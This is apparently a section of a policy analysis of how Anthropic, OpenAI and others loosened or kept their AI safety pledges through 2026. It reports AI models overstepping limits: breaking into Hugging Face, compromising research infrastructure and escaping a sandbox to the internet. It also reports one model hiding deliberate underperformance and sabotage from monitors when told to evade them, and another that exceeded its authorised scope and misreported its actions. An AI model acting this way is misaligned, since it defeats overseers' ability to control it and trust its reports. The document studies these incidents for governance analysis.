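Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described its central promise as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that language and separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thought the whole industry should do.

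Anthropic kept an unconditional promise to maintain safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons. The more demanding measures became recommendations to the industry. These included security strong enough to resist theft by well-resourced attackers, roughly Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic also replaced the two AI research thresholds with one, set at the level of the old higher threshold. It would apply to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic no longer had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, as the old lower threshold had required. The references to radiological, nuclear and cyber risks also disappeared, without explanation.

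Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of public document. The first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals such as keeping central records of all important AI development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments", though it says it will grade its progress openly and try not to lower a goal simply because it has missed it.

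The second, a Risk Report, is due every three to six months and covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. The company must state how much risk remains after its safeguards and why the benefits justify going ahead. If it argues that rivals' models pose similar dangers, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing directors, must both approve the report. These duties keep part of the deterrent in the old escape clause, since Anthropic still has to admit the danger in public.

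Anthropic must have outside experts review a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the new AI research threshold, and if it has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the conclusions. The company's officers and trustees decide whether both conditions hold. Reviewers would see an almost complete text, could not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and would publish their views. Karnofsky says that few suitable reviewers exist and that Anthropic is already trying out reviews before they are required.

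### What Anthropic promises if its rivals hold back

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out three situations in which rivals' conduct determines what Anthropic will do.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
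| Rivals are careful | "Strong evidence" that all competitors who have, or will soon have, such a model can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| One rival has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it for similar or less effort | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

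Under the version 2 clause, Anthropic's safeguards stayed in place unless a rival's conduct released the company from them. Under the appendix, Anthropic may proceed unless it has enough evidence about its rivals to oblige it to wait, so uncertainty now favours continuing rather than restraint. The appendix also leaves out what may be the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. The first two promises do not apply in such a race, however dangerous Anthropic's own model is.

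The developer in the worked example gained from a competitor clause only when it could see what its rival was doing. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the situations described there applies. Karnofsky says that the company cannot easily learn about its rivals' safeguards, or even about the abilities of models they have not released. He describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and expects it to do little good or harm. When critics asked why Anthropic had not promised to pause by default and continue only if it had evidence that its rivals were being careless, he replied that such a rule could force the company into a very costly step that nobody thought wise.

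In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix on competitors does not cover, and called the change a clarification. It also redefined the AI research threshold. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI capabilities are advancing at twice the rate expected without AI's help, plausibly because of automation. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, keeps the appendix.

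### Three reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced version 3.0. The first was that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so these tests can no longer show whether the risk is low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, partly because more capable models had appeared by the time it ended. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too unclear to do that when even its own staff were unsure.

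Anthropic's second reason was political. It had expected governments to respond as AI became more capable, but found that they had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic counts as a success of its policy. But as the company describes these laws, none requires developers to stop at a threshold.

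The third reason was that no company could meet the higher levels alone. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that meeting its top security standard, designed to resist the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

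All three rest on Anthropic's argument that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it rewrote the policy because it expected competitors to release it from its promise.

Karnofsky believes some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he does not regard the race as a coordination problem. If he is right, the second promise in the appendix will probably never apply, because it applies only if every serious competitor is careful.

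### The reward for not declaring a threshold met

Karnofsky's main argument for the change is that the old rule discouraged honest assessments of whether models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that their models would cross CBRN-4, the threshold for help to state weapons programmes, or AI R&D-5 within about two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required defences in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something similarly drastic. Anyone at Anthropic who declared a threshold met would therefore trigger a pause he considered extremely damaging and of little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

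The worked example shows why a tougher pledge can make this problem worse. Suppose the rival continues, so that stopping would lose the developer 40, and the penalty for openly breaking the pledge is 50. The developer would rather stop than openly break its promise, but it could also call its tests inconclusive and carry on. If outsiders have a one in five chance of proving that it knew better, the expected penalty for this is only 10. Doubling the penalty to 100 raises the expected penalty to 20, still well below 40. At a penalty of 50, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 80% before the developer preferred to stop.

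Version 3.0 deals with this incentive by reducing the consequences of a declaration. Anthropic can now report that a model is dangerous without having to stop, which should make its Risk Reports more candid. An alternative would have been to give the decision about thresholds to someone who would not suffer from a pause. Karnofsky describes outside review as experimental, so that option may not have been available in early 2026. A smaller version of the old incentive remains, because Anthropic also judges whether it has "clear evidence" of a lead, and would have to hold back if it concluded that it did.

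Karnofsky also defends rewriting the policy instead of waiting to use its escape clause. Many people imagined that invoking the clause would cause public alarm. He thought the evidence was so ambiguous that nobody would be alarmed, and that other developers would learn that such commitments disappear as soon as they become inconvenient. As in the trade cases, there was an easier way out than the official clause, because rewriting the policy spared Anthropic the declaration that the clause required.

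### Whether Anthropic had made a binding promise

The sharpest criticism concerned what Anthropic had led people to believe. Habryka wrote that its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. They had said, for instance, that Anthropic would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. He had replied at the time that nobody could achieve such security and that Anthropic would change the rule before it had to comply. That prediction proved correct, but it concerned only one part of the policy and came from someone who was already sceptical.

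The most quoted evidence is an exchange between a critic and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. The critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence in bold, and accused the critic of not having read the document. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said that he had been describing where the policy drew its lines and had never claimed the lines would not move. He added that he had always thought these policies would work mainly by leading to regulation, which he now considered very unlikely. Habryka was unconvinced, and compared this to a website that assures a user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

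In his post, Karnofsky says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily mistake the policy for a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that. The policy did include the right to revise from the start, but its warning about ordinary competitors dates from October 2024. Someone who joined Anthropic or defended it in 2023 because of the policy would have found only the clause about an extreme emergency.

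Time inconsistency harms others when they have relied on a promise, and critics said that people had chosen jobs because of this one. Karnofsky replied that, apart from Hubinger's remarks, he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. Habryka described specific conversations but was less specific about which decisions would have gone differently without the promise. He also argued that people in AI safety had put most of their money and talent into conditional commitments and the tests behind them, rather than into campaigning for direct limits on AI. Others disputed his estimate, and Karnofsky thought that efforts to slow AI directly had achieved no more than conditional commitments.

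Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep its promise, and prefers an open change now to a quiet breach later. Habryka likewise thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Both still hold that a company that breaks a promise for good reasons should lose some trust for having made it. Karnofsky answers that people should judge each revision on its merits, because companies that are blamed automatically will learn never to admit mistakes. The two positions are closer than they sound. Penalizing every revision would discourage useful corrections, but if revisions carried no penalty, outsiders would have no reason to rely on a pledge.

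Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would now go ahead almost regardless of risk whenever holding back was expensive. He promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for a long time at significant cost to itself, so the delay to its training in November 2026 (covered in a later section) bears on his forecast. In a separate exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Sam Bowman of Anthropic said the company had expected a more promising environment for policy and coordination. Bowman thought the new commitments still carried some weight, partly because outsiders could verify more of what the company did.

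### The view from the Centre for the Governance of AI

Williams and Freund at first had a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more favourable as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, and fall behind as a result. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else, which they thought was the best option. They valued the Risk Reports most because no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, and they especially valued the reports' coverage of internal models.

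They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Deploying in breach of a public promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead probably will not. This worried them less because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They were more concerned that other companies would weaken their pledges without adopting the extra transparency.

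They also noted that Anthropic could have bound itself more tightly without giving up much, for example by promising a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or by requiring the board to approve every model above a certain capability. They added that if competition was the problem, the company should have campaigned harder for regulation. If they are right, Anthropic could have replaced the pause with stronger promises than the ones it chose.

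### Learning or temptation

In 2023, Anthropic's staff expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model had crossed a line, but the biology results proved them wrong. They learned that danger was harder to measure than they had expected, but not that it was smaller. In May 2025, the same uncertainty led them to add safeguards as a precaution. In 2026, by contrast, the next set of safeguards would have required a pause. On this point, the change looks more like a response to the burden of restraint than to new evidence about the risk.

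Anthropic also foresaw much of the difficulty. In its 2026 announcement, it said it had recognised at the outset that it would probably be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone, and had hoped governments would step in. Karnofsky says he already believed that protecting weights from state hackers was unachievable if powerful AI came soon, but expected people to work something out. The political shift was harder to predict. Anthropic wrote its first policy a few months after well-known scientists began warning publicly of catastrophe and shortly before Britain held the first AI safety summit, when strong regulation seemed more likely than at any time since.

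Anthropic changed its central promise before any model had reached the higher thresholds, and Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since February 2025, so it was not a last-minute escape. But Anthropic's leaders already expected models to reach those thresholds within a couple of years, and Karnofsky cited the risk of leaving the change to the last moment as a reason to act early. The two smaller amendments of spring 2025 came within weeks of the obligations they affected, although Anthropic gave technical reasons for both.

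Anthropic still approves changes to the policy internally. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. It gave unusually full reasons for version 3.0 but announced it on the day it took effect, so outsiders could not object while the old promise was still in force.

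## How other developers' pledges changed, and what independent scoring found

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

Six months after Anthropic widened its escape clause to cover careless competitors, OpenAI added a similar clause to the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. OpenAI (2023) had called the first version a "living document", so revising it broke no promise, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new text as bringing "stronger requirements". Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The allowance for rivals matters more than the change for high-risk models, which is smaller than it sounds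 because the old limit applied to a model's score after safeguards.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has High capability if it makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model has Critical capability if it opens a new route to such harm. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

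The competitor clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

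This is a better escape clause than Karnofsky's short wording, because OpenAI has to produce evidence and accept some embarrassment. But OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards almost to the level of its least careful rival's. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95% of attempts to misuse a model and a rival's block 40% (invented figures). OpenAI could weaken its filters to any level above 40%. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because attackers who can already use the rival's model would gain little from a weaker version of OpenAI's.

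That reasoning holds only for misuse. The framework also requires safeguards against a model that causes harm without a malicious user, and a rival's poorly controlled model does not make OpenAI's own model safer. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lower standards elsewhere would not have made that break-in less harmful. The clause does not distinguish between the two dangers, so OpenAI would have to do so when it assessed the overall risk.

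OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. If rivals have already released something equally dangerous, the group could find weaker safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered its requirements. As with the trade escape clause, the clause may go unused because there is an easier way to get the same result.

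### The revision that OpenAI announced in August 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. Constantin reported that the company considered the framework, mostly dating from 2023, unsuited to the systems it was now building. The Hugging Face break-in had also revealed that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

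OpenAI declared Astra Critical under its existing Preparedness Framework, judged its safeguards sufficient, and released it on 3 September. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described the company as "working on a framework to codify these practices", which included a structured argument, written before a training run continues, that the run is safe. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December.

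Whether OpenAI kept its pledge to halt is therefore hard to say. It paused some training and delayed parts of Astra's development, but other Astra work continued in August under stricter controls. By 18 August it had publicly described those controls, including monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI met its condition if describing new safeguards counts as specifying a Critical standard, but not if the standard had to be in the framework. The pledge does not make clear which reading is right, and the missing revision would have been the natural place to clarify it.

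OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported a weakness in monitoring, one of the safeguards the company relied on. Astra was better behaved than its predecessor but harder to monitor, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could hide deliberate underperformance and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that these results came from adversarial tests and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often overall. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the results, but it did not need any outsider to agree that the remaining protection was enough.

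According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had written a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with new laws. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Its top tier for cyberattacks has the same definition as the Critical threshold, but reaching it does not automatically halt development. OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may not deploy the model if it isn't. The new framework has no competitor clause.

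### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Other developers' frameworks take rivals' actions into account less visibly. In its second framework, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind described its safety measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google did not say how many others would have to do so, or promise to announce it if it decided to do less.

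Meta's first *Frontier AI Framework*, published the same month, had a firmer rule. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" works as a competitor clause. Once a rival releases an equally capable model, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the attack, so Meta can conclude that the model is below the threshold and continue without announcing an exception. DeepSeek's moving lower threshold has a similar effect.

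xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 and promised a fuller version within three months, but took about six. The August version relied largely on pass marks. For example, a model had to lie in fewer than half the cases in a test of honesty under pressure. Such marks measure how a model behaves with its safeguards, and not how much harm it could do without them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no procedure at xAI that connected breaches of its thresholds to decisions about deployment.

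| Framework | What stops work | How rivals' conduct can loosen the rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical capability halts development until OpenAI specifies matching safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but must announce this and stay above the rival's level | Executives, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, with oversight by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A model at a "critical capability level" needs an approved safety case before general release | Google's adoption of the measures may depend on others | Internal councils, though the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which could halt a deployment without executives' consent |
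| Meta, February 2025 | Development stops if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk | An equally capable rival model means that Meta's is not unique | Meta, which the institute urged to set up audits |
| xAI, August 2025 | The pass marks are "effectively non-binding", in the institute's view | There is no firm stop to loosen | xAI |
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | DeepSeek may not publish top-tier weights without evidence of a safety margin | Stronger open-weight models raise the lower threshold | DeepSeek |

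The table gives Google DeepMind's and Meta's rules as they stood in 2025, and both companies have since published fuller frameworks. The institute says Google DeepMind added coverage of manipulation, misalignment and models used only inside the company, and Meta added provisions on loss of control.

All five companies can amend their own frameworks without outside consent. OpenAI's legal framework has one of the clearer procedures. It requires the company to present important changes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and to publish a log with its reasons within 30 days of the update. Outsiders may learn of a change a month after it takes effect, whereas Kydland and Prescott wanted changes to take effect only after a delay.

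The different thresholds also make it hard to show that a rival is being careless. For AI that speeds up AI research, one sign of OpenAI's Critical level is progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold includes progress at twice the rate expected without AI's help. A model could require strict safeguards under one company's rules but not the other's, without either company breaking a promise.

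OpenAI has said that it lacks the information its competitor clause requires. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by the company's leaders for common standards. They said OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Without that knowledge, OpenAI would struggle to "rigorously confirm" that a rival's safeguards are weaker.

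The proposal would require every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a common capability threshold. OpenAI suggested basing the threshold partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its own internal code. OpenAI did not say how the threshold would be enforced.

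### What the scoring studies measure

From July 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public disclosures to score sixteen companies against a detailed rubric. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

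These scores measure what companies disclosed about their conduct. A company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would score zero, while one that described its measures in detail might score well even if they failed. The promises were also unconditional, and none required a company to stop work, so the study is better evidence about whether companies keep ordinary promises than about whether they would pause.

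The researchers who found twelve companies' safety frameworks too vague to check also scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers thought the low scores might be natural in such a young field, but a company that combined the best practices already in use among its peers would score 54%.

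This method can identify a vague promise, but it cannot predict whether a company will keep a clear one. Anthropic had the highest score in that study, published in December 2025, and less than three months later it dropped its promise to pause. A company could even raise its score by writing a precise pledge it did not intend to keep.

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

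| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The overall grade does not estimate how likely a company is to keep its pledges, because it also reflects matters such as user privacy, watermarking and military contracts. The framework grade comes closer to doing so, but it uses the same four headings (identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk) as the study of twelve frameworks. The grade and the study both rank Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had used different standards. DeepSeek's F predates its framework.

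The institute's finding most relevant to credibility is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach their red lines, with some citing competitors' conduct. Reviewers called this a moving goalpost and thought it had undermined safety frameworks generally. The evidence is clearest for Anthropic, which removed an explicit promise. Google DeepMind had less to weaken, since its 2024 framework already allowed "additional protocols" instead of a pause.

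The institute also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option to slow or pause development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. In each case, the pause depended on several well-resourced companies in different countries stopping together on verifiable terms, and no company offered to stop first. The companies also did not define what would start or end the pause, or who would judge. In the terms of the worked example, each developer was asking for assurance without supplying any.

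The Future of Life Institute is an advocate in this debate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long sought aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A company can therefore get a lower grade simply for disagreeing with the institute. Readers can check changes in the companies' wording themselves, so the finding about pauses depends much less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do.

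Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe. Mistral's objection is fair to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why the company had no published framework after promising one at Seoul. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey. Tegmark took the other five companies' responses as a sign that companies cared about the results.

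Events at OpenAI in the month the index appeared show how little can be learned about conduct from such scores. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with varied outside testers. That same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. California later sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has yet ruled on the allegation. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models, source code and monitoring systems, which should let them examine conduct that an index based on published documents would miss.

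### Whether the changes came near thresholds

If time inconsistency were the main cause, companies would tend to loosen their pledges shortly before they had to act on them. Some of the timing fits. OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, when it wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create meaningful risks of severe harm, and it first treated a model as High in biology that July. Anthropic's smaller amendments that spring also fit.

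But rivals were also catching up. OpenAI gave the "growing number of labs producing frontier AI models" as one reason for updating its framework, and DeepSeek had surprised the industry with a strong reasoning model in January 2025. Leading developers tend to approach similar capabilities at about the same time, so a company nearing its threshold usually has a rival close behind. The dates of the 2025 changes therefore can't show whether developers were tempted to escape their promises or afraid of being the only ones to keep them. Competition is a somewhat likelier explanation for Anthropic's change in February 2026, because its leaders thought the higher thresholds might still be up to two years away.

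New laws seem to explain other changes. The institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. OpenAI's legal framework, written for California and the European Union, covers smaller disasters and makes no exception for rivals. Legal deadlines may therefore lead companies to write more complete documents even while competition leads them to weaken their pledges to pause.

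OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is the main exception to the pattern that time inconsistency predicts. Astra reached the highest threshold, and the company tightened its safeguards without first loosening the text of its pledge or invoking its competitor clause. The Hugging Face break-in had just made lax safeguards look riskier, so the case does not show what OpenAI would have done at that threshold without an accident.

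## Restraint that developers did exercise in 2026

Astra was one of several cases in 2026 in which a developer stopped, delayed or withheld work despite strong commercial reasons to continue. These cases disprove the simple prediction from time inconsistency that companies never stop when stopping is costly. But they differ in what prompted the developer to stop, how much it gave up and whether outsiders could check, so some are much better evidence about pledges than others.

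### OpenAI's pause in July and August

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that runs code during training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It also stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and restored these functions gradually. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks) on its latest models intended for release.

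OpenAI had already paused one model on a smaller scale. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the same day, describes a model trained for very long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI cut off access and used the failures to build new tests and monitoring before restoring it.

OpenAI gave differing accounts of what caused the two-week pause. On 18 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also cited the evidence that Astra might be Critical. In September it wrote that it had paused after the Hugging Face incident. The later account fits the dates better, because the first evidence about Astra came on 7 August and the pause seems to have begun before then.

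Separately, the Critical threshold led OpenAI, from 7 August, to run Astra only in its most secure research environments and to monitor every use of the model with tools. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved them. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when it decided that the new security requirements were in place. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a threshold written in advance changing what a developer did.

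OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. In the week after 7 August, its allocation of computing power to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power measured, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The earlier shutdown had cut training much more sharply, but the threshold mostly led researchers to work on other models. OpenAI concluded that any discussion of pacing should cover what companies do with the computing power that new rules free up. It also stressed, in *Pacing our model development*, that it had not paused all research, training or products.

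Outsiders could check little of this as it happened. OpenAI told the US administration that it would delay Astra, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but OpenAI announced the two-week pause only after it was over.

OpenAI also judged for itself that Astra was safe enough to release. In one of its tests, the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two tests measured different behaviour, so both results may be right, but OpenAI relied on its own when it decided to proceed.

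OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to follow with a programme for defenders. It warned ordinary customers that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The limits on cybersecurity use lasted beyond the pause, and OpenAI probably gave up some revenue from the customers who most wanted those abilities.

### A second pause and a withheld model

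On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training exploited a configuration error to reach a public chatbot, though it was supposed to have no internet access. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. If this alert was in that category, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours. Even so, the August rule is a good example of a small conditional pledge, because it has a clear condition, a deadline and an action that takes minutes.

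OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its isolated research environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

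OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported weaknesses found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Outside review had begun, but nobody outside the company had to approve the restart.

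On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. This was a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. In tests it carried on with projects without asking permission and sometimes misreported its actions. It was also less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, which customers would have valued.

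The Preparedness Framework did not require OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because its thresholds measure what a model can do, and the problem was how this model behaved. The model had also caused no known accident. One day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI gave up the launch of a product meant for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, though it could keep selling the existing Astra. News reports differed on whether the release had been postponed or cancelled; *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) described it as cancelled. Without a published standard for release, outsiders could not tell what would count as going back on the decision.

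### Anthropic's restraint before November

Anthropic's longest delay came before any of OpenAI's. In April it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

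Anthropic's safety framework did not prompt this delay. Two months before the April announcement, the company had removed the references to cyber risks from its policy, along with the promise to pause. It then delayed the model because of cyber risks anyway, which may have been its largest commercial sacrifice of the year. The secrecy also failed in part. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) recounts that an unauthorised group got into the model on the day of the announcement.

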